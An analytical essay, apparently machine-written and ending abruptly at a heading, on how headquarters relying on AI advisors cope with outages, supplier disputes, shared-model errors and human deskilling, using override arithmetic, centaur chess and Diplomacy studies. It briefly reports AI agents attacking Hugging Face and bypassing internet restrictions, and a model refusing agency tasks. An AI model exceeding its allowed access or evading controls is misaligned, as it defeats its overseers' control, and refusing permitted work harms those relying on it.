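*Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) defines a robust system as one that withstands trouble without changing its decisions or set-up, and an adaptable system as one that changes them. If an enemy jams the radio link between a headquarters and an advisor running on a distant server, the headquarters is robust if the signal is strong enough to get through anyway and its staff can carry on as before. An adaptable staff might realize that the jamming means an attack is coming and move its reserves.

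Redundancy means having spares, such as a second link or a second officer who can do the same job. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) distinguishes it from diversity, which keeps the spares from failing together. Two radios on the same frequency are redundant, but one jammer can silence both. Replacing one of the radios with a buried cable adds diversity, because the jammer doesn't affect the cable.

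Suppose the link goes down anyway. A resilient staff can work from paper maps and yesterday's reports, making decisions that are slower and somewhat worse but still acceptable, and then tell the advisor what has changed when the link returns. *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016) distinguishes robustness, which determines how much performance a system loses, from resiliency, which determines how quickly the system regains it. Recovery usually takes longer after heavier damage, but it can also go wrong for other reasons. If nobody wrote down the orders given during the outage, the restored advisor will plan as if units were still in their old positions.

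Woods (2018) argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that resilience is something a system can do, not something it has. An inspector can count a headquarters' spare servers, but needs an exercise to find out whether its staff can plan when the servers fail.

### Lost links and bad data

Armies at war routinely lose communications. Military Times describes Ukrainian units whose links failed under Russian electronic warfare, leaving small-unit leaders to make important decisions with incomplete information and little guidance. These cases don't show how good the decisions were. A national headquarters probably loses contact less often than a platoon does, because it has generators, cables and several ways to send a message.

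When an enemy corrupts the advisor's data, the failure is harder to notice than a blank screen because the advisor keeps producing tidy plans. War on the Rocks warns that a headquarters with too few human analysts may just process a false picture of the battlefield very efficiently. It argues that Chinese headquarters are an inviting target for this deception if they use software to make up for weak officers.

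Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) point out in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* that detecting a fault has limited value if nobody has the authority to pause the system. A duty officer who becomes suspicious at three in the morning may not have that authority, or may be unsure of it. Recovery is also harder than after a power cut, because the staff has to work out when the false reports began and which past decisions relied on them.

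### When the service stops

The Pentagon ended the service in its dispute with Anthropic, though it can look as if Anthropic cut off the military.

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep supplying the department during that time and that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts these events and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier.

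Many civilian agencies lost access to Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management announced an immediate block, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency would want to do this before it has to give up a tool.

Manson and Eastland reported in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran after the designation took effect, and that Claude was one of the models installed on Maven Smart System. A Pentagon memorandum of 5 March gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In August a government lawyer said that the department intended to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked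 the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. MeriTalk reported that a spokesperson later confirmed the department had stopped using them. The wind-down took about seven months, so the military had time to prepare.

Whether the exclusion was lawful is still in dispute. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of the company under a different statute. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

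The two rulings also address different ways a supplier might interrupt an advisor. A Pentagon memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. The California court found no support for this warning. Once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it.

The appeals court accepted a different concern, that Claude might refuse a task during an operation because of how Anthropic had trained it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government offered evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court seems to describe the same incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial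 version instead of the one built for national security work.

How exposed a headquarters is to its supplier depends partly on where the model runs. The supplier can switch off a service on its own servers in minutes. A copy on the military's servers will keep running after a dispute, but it will gradually become outdated because Anthropic releases new models as complete replacements and doesn't update old ones. Neither arrangement helps if the model refuses a request. Someone then has to do that work by hand immediately, even though everything else is running normally.

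OpenAI has also halted some of its own systems for safety reasons. In July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on work that could execute code. In September the company announced a pause of "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model to get answers. News reports described the announcement as a halt to training, and its wording doesn't make clear whether any customer lost service, so it isn't a documented case of a supplier withdrawing an advisor.

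A company could withdraw an advisor only partially. If it stopped its customers' models from using tools, a chatbot could still draft a memo from what the user typed in, but an agent that searches intelligence reports and runs calculations would be useless. A staff that had planned only for a total outage might take some time to notice how much it had lost.

### One error in many headquarters

In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that widespread reliance on shared AI systems, which they call "algorithmic monoculture", removes the differences in thinking that help people recognize novelty, deception and surprise. They draw this argument from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, but simple arithmetic also supports it.

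Suppose three allied governments each consult an advisor that is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If the advisors make their mistakes independently, all three are wrong together on one question in a thousand, and a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If all three governments use the same model with the same reports and get the same answers, they are all wrong together on one question in ten, and voting does not improve accuracy. Each government's advice is as good as before, but the alliance can no longer catch errors by comparing answers, and its ministers may become more confident when they all agree.

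Real cases fall in between. Allies have different intelligence and ask different questions, so even the same model will sometimes give them different answers. But buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes, since the companies train them on much of the same text.

The advantage of a shared model is that its thousands of users are more likely to find a fault, and a single repair can then fix it for everybody. This works well for frequent mistakes that do little harm, such as a wrong fuel calculation, but badly for a mistaken judgment about whether a rival will go to war, because every ally may discover the error at the same time.

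People can restore some of the lost diversity, but only if they think before they read the advice. Liu and colleagues suggest that trainees make their own assessment before seeing the machine's recommendation, then record why they changed their minds. Allied staffs could do the same and compare their first assessments, which would be a much stronger check than consulting three officials who have all read the same advisor's briefing.

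### Smaller headquarters

A large headquarters is easy to find and worth attacking with a missile. Drones can see its vehicles, generators and tents, and its radio signals reveal its position. Army planners are already redesigning command posts to be more spread out and mobile, partly because of what Ukrainian forces have learned about hiding and moving quickly. War on the Rocks argues that AI makes this easier. If software gathers reports and keeps estimates up to date, a few officers can do work that used to need a whole section. They need less equipment, transmit less, and can work from several sites, so one strike is less likely to kill them all.

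But many of the people the software replaces also served as backups. If the chief of a five-person logistics section is killed, four others still know where the fuel is, whereas a one-person section would have nobody left who knows. War on the Rocks counts this overlap among the ways a headquarters survives severed links or the loss of a section chief mid-crisis.

Suppose that each logistics officer has a 10% chance of being out of action on the critical day, independently of the others. A headquarters with one officer then has a 10% chance of having none that day, while a headquarters with three has a 0.1% chance. If all three work in a building that has a 5% chance of being hit, the chance of losing them all rises to about 5%, which is still better than relying on one officer at a hidden site. Putting the three in separate places protects against both individual losses and a single strike.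 The headquarters could therefore disperse without cutting its staff from three to one, which is the step that adds risk.

Dispersal also has a drawback, because officers at separate sites need communication links to work together, and an enemy will jam them. *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* adds that complex failures in a military command become more likely as its parts collaborate more closely.

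A single point of failure is easy to miss on an ordinary day, since one officer with a good advisor may produce as much as five did before. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem in teams where every difficult case goes to the same specialist. Such a team looks well coordinated until the specialist is away. War on the Rocks recommends making most staff cuts among people who produce information and keeping those with the experience to challenge it, and proposes that the Pentagon try this in one pilot headquarters first. The trial would be more informative if the organizers sometimes removed a key officer and the network on the same day.

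### What practice is worth

A headquarters can prepare for failure by regularly planning without its advisor. Practice takes time, though, so the question is when it pays.

Suppose that decisions succeed 90% of the time with the advisor. Without it, a staff that practices succeeds 70% of the time. A staff that doesn't practice succeeds only 50% of the time, because unused skills fade. Practice also takes hours away from learning to work with the advisor, which lowers the success rate of aided decisions by one point, to 89%. If the advisor is available for 90% of decisions, the overall success rates are

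$$\text{with practice: } 0.9 \times 89 + 0.1 \times 70 = 87.1$$

$$\text{without practice: } 0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 50 = 86.0$$

Practice wins by 1.1 points. It costs one point on each of the many decisions taken with the advisor and gains twenty on each of the few taken without it. Let *a* be the share of decisions for which the advisor is available, and let *w* be how many times more a decision matters if it falls during an outage. Practice is worthwhile when

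$$20\,w\,(1 - a) > a.$$

| How much more decisions matter during an outage | Practice pays if availability is below | Equivalent outage time per year |
|---|---|---|
| the same (*w* = 1) | 95.2% | 17 days |
| 5 times as much | 99.0% | 3.6 days |
| 20 times as much | 99.75% | 22 hours |

The last column assumes that decisions are spread evenly over the year. If outages were random, they would mostly fall on ordinary days, and *w* would be close to 1. But a sensible enemy waits to jam the link until the hour before an attack, when a few decisions may settle the campaign, because jamming it earlier gains little and gives the staff time to find a way around it. The advisor might then be available for 99.5% of the year and still be missing when the government needs it most. Politics can also remove the advisor at a critical time, without anyone planning it that way. Trump's order against Anthropic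 came when the military was relying on Claude for operations against Iran, and without a phase-out the military would have lost it during a war.

Practice may also make an attack on the advisor less attractive. Losing the advisor lowers the unpracticed staff's success rate from 90% to 50%, a gain of 40 points for the enemy, while the same attack on the practiced staff gains only 19 points. An enemy with few chances to disrupt a network might therefore use them elsewhere. The calculation above omits this benefit because it treats the advisor's availability as fixed.

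The result depends heavily on the twenty-point gap, which is invented. If practice raised unaided success by only five points, it would be worthwhile only when availability was below about 83%, assuming all decisions are equally important. The evidence on training is modest and indirect. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of 37 studies of workplace resilience programs that found an average improvement of 0.21 standard deviations. The effect was 0.26 soon after the training and only 0.07 at later follow-ups. These programs taught people to cope with pressure at work, which is very different from planning a campaign without software, but the decline suggests one course at the start of an officer's career won't be enough.

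The type of practice probably matters too. Liu and colleagues recommend rehearsing for times when the tool is unavailable and times when its output is degraded. They also suggest occasionally giving less experienced workers tasks without AI, to see whether it is helping them learn or hiding a loss of skill. John Spencer, a retired Army officer, told Military Times that armies have to put people under stress to test their judgment. A staff that works without its advisor every Friday morning, rested and with a week's notice, is preparing for a much easier failure than an enemy would choose.

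### Whether backup machines would be cheaper

Instead of training people, a commander could buy a second advisor. Software doesn't get tired or forget how to plan, and it doesn't need regular practice. Suppose the backup is weaker than the main advisor, so that decisions made with it succeed 80% of the time, or 79% if the staff also spends time practicing alone. The main advisor is again available for 90% of decisions, and all decisions matter equally.

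| Backup | Success without practice | Success with practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| Works in 20% of outages | 86.6% | 87.3% |
| Works in 90% of outages | 88.7% | 87.9% |

A backup that nearly always works is clearly better than practice, and adding practice to it makes things slightly worse. If the backup usually fails along with the main advisor, it helps little, and practice is worth having with or without it. The turning point is a backup that works in about 52% of outages, or about 87% if decisions made during outages matter five times as much.

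Whether a backup advisor helps depends on why the main one failed. A second supplier works well if the first is banned, and a small model on a battery-powered laptop works well if a cable is cut. Neither helps much against false reports, because the backup would read the same reports as the main advisor. A backup on the same network as the main advisor is nearly useless against jamming.

The Pentagon's experience in early 2026 shows that a replacement can exist and still not be ready. Until recently, Claude had been the only AI system that could operate in the department's classified cloud, according to Manson and Eastland. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported an official's concession that it would be hard to replace quickly because competitors were "just behind" in specialized government uses. By the end of February the military had an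 agreement to use Grok in classified systems, but sources doubted that it would be a like-for-like replacement, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* quotes Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, on another reason for the delay: "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop." The department's choice of models has grown since then, so buying a spare should now be easier. The staff still has to test it, connect it to the right data and learn to use it before the main advisor fails.

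Backup systems suit failures that somebody has foreseen. Psych Safety's *Resilience is a Verb*, which summarizes Woods's argument, classes redundancy and automatic failovers as robustness and uses "resilience" for handling disturbances that nobody designed for. A staff that can plan on paper can use the same skill whether the advisor fails because of a jammer, a court ruling or a model that refuses a request. It won't plan as well as a working backup would, and officers who learned their trade from the advisor may repeat some of its mistakes. The case for keeping such a staff is therefore strongest when a failure could stop all the machines at once.

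A headquarters can run exercises in which a team plays the enemy and chooses when to attack, then use the results to estimate how often an attack that disables the main advisor also disables the backup. The staff should finish the exercise without either advisor, which would also replace the invented 70% with a real figure.

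## Why a stronger advisor leaves less for a person to correct

A staff that can plan without its advisor is valuable when the advisor is down. When the advisor is working, a leader who just accepts or rejects its recommendations can improve on it only by rejecting bad ones. A better advisor makes fewer bad recommendations, so the leader has fewer chances to help and more chances to reject a good one by mistake.

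### The override condition

Suppose each decision has one right option and one wrong one, so that overriding bad advice always gives the right decision. The advisor is right with probability *a*. The leader overrides wrong advice with probability *s* and right advice with probability *f*. (In the first worked example, *s* counted spoiled decisions. Here it is the rate at which the leader catches bad advice.) The team is right when the leader accepts right advice or overrides wrong advice, so

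$$T = a(1-f) + (1-a)s.$$

The leader adds value when T is greater than *a*, which simplifies to

$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The left side measures how well the leader tells bad advice from good. The right side is the number of good recommendations the advisor makes for every bad one. For a leader who catches 60% of bad recommendations and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, the left side is six. This leader adds value only if the advisor makes fewer than six good recommendations for each bad one, meaning the advisor is right less than about 86% of the time.

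| Advisor alone | Good recommendations per bad one | Team | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 81% | 72% |
| 80% | 4 | 84% | 60% |
| 90% | 9 | 87% | 40% |
| 95% | 19 | 88.5% | 24% |
| 99% | 99 | 89.7% | 6% |

The leader is equally discerning in every row, and the team improves with each one. A government that compared this year's decisions with last year's would therefore see steady progress and might not notice that its leader had begun to lower the score. The team can never pass 90%, because the leader rejects a tenth of the good advice however good the advisor becomes.

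Overriding less often doesn't solve the problem. If the leader halves both rates, catching 30% of bad advice and rejecting 5% of good advice, the team with the 95% advisor scores 91.75%. The loss is smaller, but the leader still does net harm because the ratio between the two rates is still six. The leader could change that only by getting better at telling good advice from bad. This may become harder, because an advisor's developers will probably fix its obvious mistakes first, leaving the ones that people find difficult to spot.

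### What the condition leaves out

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. With the 95% advisor, the same leader is worth having if accepting a bad recommendation does more than about 3.2 times as much damage as rejecting a good one. This could easily be true when the advisor recommends a missile strike, since wrongly refusing may delay the strike by a day while wrongly agreeing may start a war. But when the advisor recommends waiting and the leader wants to strike, the same reasoning favors following the advisor. The difference in harm therefore supports a right to refuse drastic action more than a general habit of overriding the advisor.

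The leader may also know something the advisor doesn't. A foreign minister who has just learned that the neighbouring country's president is dying can reasonably reject a plan that assumes the president will stay in power. The relevant figure is how often the advisor is right when it lacks a fact that important, which may be far less than 95% of the time. The minister could also give the advisor the news and ask again, and would then add value by supplying information rather than by overriding the advisor.

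Leaders could instead override the advisor only where it is known to be weak. Suppose the 95% advisor is right only 60% of the time about one secretive neighbour, and that a tenth of all decisions concern that neighbour. The advisor must then be right nearly 99% of the time on everything else. A leader with the usual rates who overrides only on decisions about the neighbour raises the team's accuracy on those decisions from 60% to 78%, and its overall accuracy from 95% to 96.8%. Overriding on all decisions would reduce overall accuracy to 88.5%.

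Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a related arrangement in which software controlled when people saw advice. The 1,096 participants, recruited online, first estimated how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of pretrial release. Some then always saw an algorithm's estimate, while others saw it only when a second program predicted that it would improve on theirs. Another group saw it exactly when it was closer to the truth than their own, which was possible only because the outcomes were already on record.

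| Who made the estimate | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| People without advice | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| People always shown the advice | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| People shown the advice when the program judged it useful | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| People shown the advice only when it was better | 0.825 | 0.653 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 | about 0.60 |

Higher scores are better, and the quadratic score penalizes large errors more heavily. People who always saw the advice did worse than the algorithm on both measures, though they could have matched it by copying every estimate. With selective advice, people beat the algorithm on one measure but did worse on the other. With perfectly timed advice, they beat it on both, so people could contribute something, but the program that chose when to advise them was right only 74% of the time. The participants weren't judges, and a strategic advisor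 would rarely have thousands of settled cases to learn its users' strengths from.

### Centaur chess

Chess has the longest public record of people working with machines that kept improving. World champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. The next year he introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes the original idea as a division of labour in which the engine would calculate tactics and the person would supply strategic judgment and longer-term plans.

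Eight "freestyle" tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008, open to people, engines and centaur teams of both. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a centaur team consistently took first place, although engines were already better than the best people. Centaur players said that knowing their engine's strengths and weaknesses was an important part of their success. Kasparov also emphasized process, since managing several engines well could make up for being weaker at chess. In terms of the override condition, the winners seem to have known which of the engine's suggestions to doubt.

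People's role changed as engines improved. At first people handled strategy while engines handled tactics, but Kasparov observed that people later acted more as "quality control", checking that the engine's moves fitted their broader plans. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) cites this observation in arguing for the use of centaurs in wargames, and presents a human and machine together as stronger than either alone. That was true in the freestyle tournaments, but it can't safely be assumed with much stronger machines.

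Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through 3,281 tournaments between 2000 and 2017. The same people played conventional chess, centaur chess and engine chess, in which a person chooses an engine and adjusts its settings before it plays alone. In conventional games, a player with a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, playing strength had almost no effect on the result, and in engine games it had no detectable effect.

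The strength of the engine didn't predict the result either. Good engines were free or cheap, and when a private engine used a better method, open-source developers soon copied it. Governments may have less equal access to advisors, in which case the better machine could still decide a contest.

Skill at working with engines did predict success. Krakowski and colleagues measured it from a player's earlier results in centaur and engine tournaments, and a player one standard deviation better at this was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. This result partly reflects past winners continuing to win, so they also counted how many different engines a player had used, and found that players with wider experience lost fewer centaur games. The useful skills seem to include choosing an engine, tuning it to exploit an opponent's weaknesses and building the databases it draws on.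 But despite an extensive search, Krakowski and colleagues found no source that explains exactly how people add value in engine tournaments. Their evidence on those tournaments is also thin, with only 122 games in the main analysis.

Skill at chess and skill with engines were unrelated in centaur games. In engine games they were negatively related, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. An army that promotes its best traditional planners to supervise its automated advisors may therefore be selecting for the wrong skill.

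These results explain why one person with an engine beats another, but leave open whether either would have done better by accepting every move the engine suggested. Wins were also rarer in games with engines. Draws made up 39% of conventional games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games, and unusually bad moves were about a sixth as common in centaur games as in conventional ones. A skilled operator has fewer mistakes to exploit when nearly everyone makes good moves.

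### When the machine pulls ahead

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested added value more directly, using simulated teams instead of real people. One partner, Maia, is a program trained to imitate human players, and it plays at the level of a good amateur. The other, Leela, learned chess by playing itself. The team played 1,000 games against a third engine, Stockfish. Whenever the partners disagreed, a "manager" chose between their two moves.

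With partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A strong engine acting as manager raised the score to 0.50 at best, although it would have scored 0.94 playing for itself. It probably fell short because it evaluated each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game. A general can make a similar mistake by choosing a plan that would work only with better troops. A manager trained only to recognize which partner to trust in which position scored 0.54. An "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies scored 0.80.

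Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions. Both realistic managers still beat Leela alone when its lead over Maia was moderate, but neither did when the lead was larger. The oracle still made substantial gains, mostly by choosing Maia's move on a few occasions when it mattered a great deal. Some human-like moves would therefore have improved even a far stronger machine's play, but neither realistic manager could tell which ones. Real centaurs might do better than these managers because they could investigate a position instead of just picking a move.

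The known weak spots had also become harder to describe. Experiments in the last century found that machines were better at tactics and people were better at positional problems, especially those involving pawns. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for a similar rule in the trained manager's choices, but no single ordinary feature of a position explained them. A complex combination of features partly explained them, but a simple weighted sum didn't. A leader can remember a rule such as "check its advice on pawns", but can't easily apply one that only a neural network can express.

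They also doubt that skill with machines can replace all knowledge of the game. The trained manager had learned something about how the pieces threaten one another, and they expect a person who knew no chess to fail as a centaur. Krakowski's results are compatible with this, since everyone in that sample could play.

Ciancarini and Pareschi describe the general pattern as a moving boundary. As the machine gets stronger, human intervention in individual moves can become an "asymmetric error channel", in which a person has few opportunities to improve a choice and many to spoil it. People may still be useful in setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions, which is plausible but needs separate evidence. Few of the studies they reviewed from 2023 onwards examined whether a person and a machine did better together than the stronger of the two alone.

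### Evidence from other tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. The researchers screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They combined 370 results from these experiments, expressing each difference in performance in standard deviations. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

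| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Team against the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| Team against the better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 |

On average, people did better with AI help, but the teams did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone. Showing people the system's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

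The AI systems in these experiments are old, so the averages are now mostly of historical interest. The contrast between the last two rows is likely to hold for longer, because it fits the override condition. One experiment in the sample shows that the person's ability matters as well as the machine's. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 90%. The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain why adding a person made the results worse for hotel reviews and better for birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

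People made the final choice in over 95% of the systems, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and machines in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Tasks that involved creating text, images or other content also showed a small gain (0.19), which was not clearly different from zero but was significantly better than the result for choosing among options. A leader might therefore contribute more by helping the staff draft courses of action than by choosing among finished ones, although only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks.

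Newer evidence has not reversed the main pattern. In the Kickstarter tournament, combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave a less accurate result than the model's ranking alone. Ferrario and colleagues also point out that researchers understand little about how a team's advantage holds up when developers update the AI. A ministry may have good evidence that its analysts improved last year's advisor, but an upgrade from 80% to 90% accuracy would be enough to make the leader in the first table a hindrance instead of a help.

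### Advice in the game of Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to statecraft than chess is. Seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate, write their moves in secret and then reveal them simultaneously, so promises may turn out to be lies. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays the full game and negotiates in English. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that in an online league Cicero scored over twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

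Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an advisor. They ran 12 games of Diplomacy with 41 players, some experienced and some new to the game. Each turn, the software randomly chose whether each player received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Players who received both gained the most territory, and those who received only moves also tended to gain. Suggested messages alone were associated with worse results, which is consistent with earlier research in which people communicated better than Cicero. With advice, newcomers played about as well as veterans.

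| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 6.4% | 3.4% |

These rates understate how much the advice influenced players. At the start of a turn, newcomers' planned moves overlapped with the suggestions by 80%, often without the newcomers formally accepting anything. By the end of the turn, the overlap was about 70%. Players also reworded many of the suggested messages before sending them.

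Rejecting the advice sometimes clearly worked. One player, as Italy, had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. The advisor suggested feigning ignorance in reply to Russia's questions. The player ignored this, asked Turkey to support the defence of Warsaw, and held the city. But Gu and colleagues don't count how many departures from the advice helped and how many hurt, so the experiment can't supply values for *s* and *f*.

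The study shows that people played better with Cicero's advice, but not whether advised people play better than Cicero alone. Cicero also played in these games for itself and won eight of the twelve, which is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. If each of the 41 people played once and Cicero filled the other seats, it held about half of them and would have won about six games by luck. The people also had advice on only some of their turns. A better test would have Cicero play certain seats alone in some games and advised people play the same seats in others.

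A stronger advisor may also provoke more mistaken overrides, because its good advice can look wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Diplodocus, a program related to Cicero that plays Diplomacy without negotiation. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, observed that Diplodocus often abandoned areas that people would consider vital and pushed into others that were easier to defend. A veteran would probably have rejected such a plan. If an advisor's best ideas are also its strangest, *f* could rise with the advisor's accuracy, and overriding would stop helping at an accuracy below the 86% in the example.

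### From chess to strategy

Leaders may eventually do best by accepting whatever their advisors recommend, depending on whether strategy resembles chess in the ways that made human corrections useless there.

Because chess has fixed rules, an engine can practise against itself endlessly, and what it learned last year still works. Krakowski and colleagues acknowledge that most business strategy is more uncertain than chess. A government's advisor might be right 95% of the time in ordinary years and much less often after a coup or a new weapon changes what other states can do. Overriding the advisor could then become useful again, but only if the leader copes with the surprise better than the advisor does. If the leader catches 30% of bad advice in the confusion and rejects 20% of good advice, overriding helps only when the advisor is right less than 60% of the time.

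King notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that chess players can see the whole board, whereas opponents in politics and war may mislead one another. The game Diplomacy includes secret plans and broken promises, yet the AI system Cicero still played it better than most people. Deception therefore does not guarantee that people can correct a machine, although the game has fixed rules and real diplomacy does not.

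Every chess game produces a score, which lets engines improve and lets players learn whether their interventions help. Strategic advice, with the main exception of forecasting, has no such clear score. An advisor may therefore improve more slowly, which would keep overrides useful for longer. But leaders would also find it harder to learn which advice to reject, and nobody could tell when overrides had started to do more harm than good.

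The comparison is weakest when the person and the advisor have different goals. A chess player and an engine both want to win, so departing from the best move is always a mistake. The Diplomacy advisor sometimes recommended attacking a country the player wanted as an ally, and Gu and colleagues suspect that its advice served Cicero's aims more than the player's. Refusing such advice isn't an error, even if the attack would have gained territory. Similarly, a leader who keeps troops at home to protect peace talks may be rejecting the advisor's aim, and making the advisor more accurate wouldn't make that refusal wrong.

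A leader can abuse this defence by describing a bad forecast as a difference in values. One precaution is to have the leader write down their priorities before seeing the recommendation, then run the advisor again with those priorities. If the leader still disagrees, the dispute is probably about what will happen, and the override condition applies.

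## How reliance on advice weakens human skill

A leader's overrides may stop helping because the advisor improves, but the leader can also get worse at overriding while the advisor stays the same. This can happen through inattention, lack of practice, or never having learned the work.

People who accept a machine's advice unchecked because of automation bias still have the skill to catch a mistake but don't use it. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road, though they presumably knew how to brake.

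Deskilling is the loss of competence through disuse. A planner who has let software compare supply routes for five years may check its answer carefully and still miss an error. Lost apprenticeship affects newcomers. If software drafts every route comparison, a new lieutenant never makes the mistakes that taught the planner to compare routes.

The table below applies the override condition to four invented leaders. Their advisor is right 80% of the time in every case.

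| Leader | Bad advice caught | Good advice rejected | Team is right | Leader alone is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and attentive | 60% | 10% | 84% | 70% |
| Skilled, but checks only half the advice | 30% | 5% | 82% | 70% |
| Out of practice | 40% | 15% | 76% | 55% |
| Never trained | 20% | 20% | 68% | 50% |

The inattentive leader still adds something to the advisor's score and could recover the rest tomorrow by checking every recommendation again. The leader who is out of practice lowers the score and needs retraining. The untrained leader can't tell good advice from bad, and teaching that may take years. The last two would each score 80% by accepting every recommendation, but they would give up their authority and be of little use during an outage.

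These problems also make one another worse, because people who stop checking get less practice, and people without practice have less to teach their juniors. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) treat misplaced trust and "capability erosion" as separate risks, and warn that reducing one risk can worsen another. For example, detailed explanations should help people judge a recommendation, but they can overload a busy reader, who then accepts the recommendation without checking it.

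### The argument from coup d'oeil

Clausewitz used the term *coup d'oeil*, French for "glance", for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation at once and see what matters in it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argued in November 2026 that AI-supported command erodes this ability, which commanders develop through education, experience and repeated independent decisions. On this view, even an advisor whose recommendations are all good can damage command. Commanders who habitually defer to it make fewer independent decisions, so their own ability weakens and their successors fail to develop it.

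Evidence supports parts of this argument. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat say that people working with AI can outperform people working alone, which is consistent with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add that the benefit fades once people stop checking the AI's output. That is plausible, but Vaccaro's averages compare final scores and don't measure how much people checked the output. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also say that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. Automation bias is well documented, but that range is much higher than the rates in the national-security experiments described below. Acceptance probably varies a great deal with the task, so a single range is unlikely to hold for all commanders.

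The idea that practice produces *coup d'oeil* rests on Clausewitz and military tradition. Klein's research on firefighters offers some support, but Hill and Gerras doubt that war gives the feedback needed to build such skill. If they are right, some of what commanders call *coup d'oeil* is just unfounded confidence, and an advisor that displaced it would do no harm.

The central claim, that automated advisors erode commanders' skill over time, is a prediction. To test it, researchers would give commanders unfamiliar situations to handle under time pressure and without software, before and after a year or two of working with an advisor, and compare them with a group that spent the same period without one. The closest evidence so far comes from people who identify aircraft, examine patients and write software.

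### Who follows wrong advice

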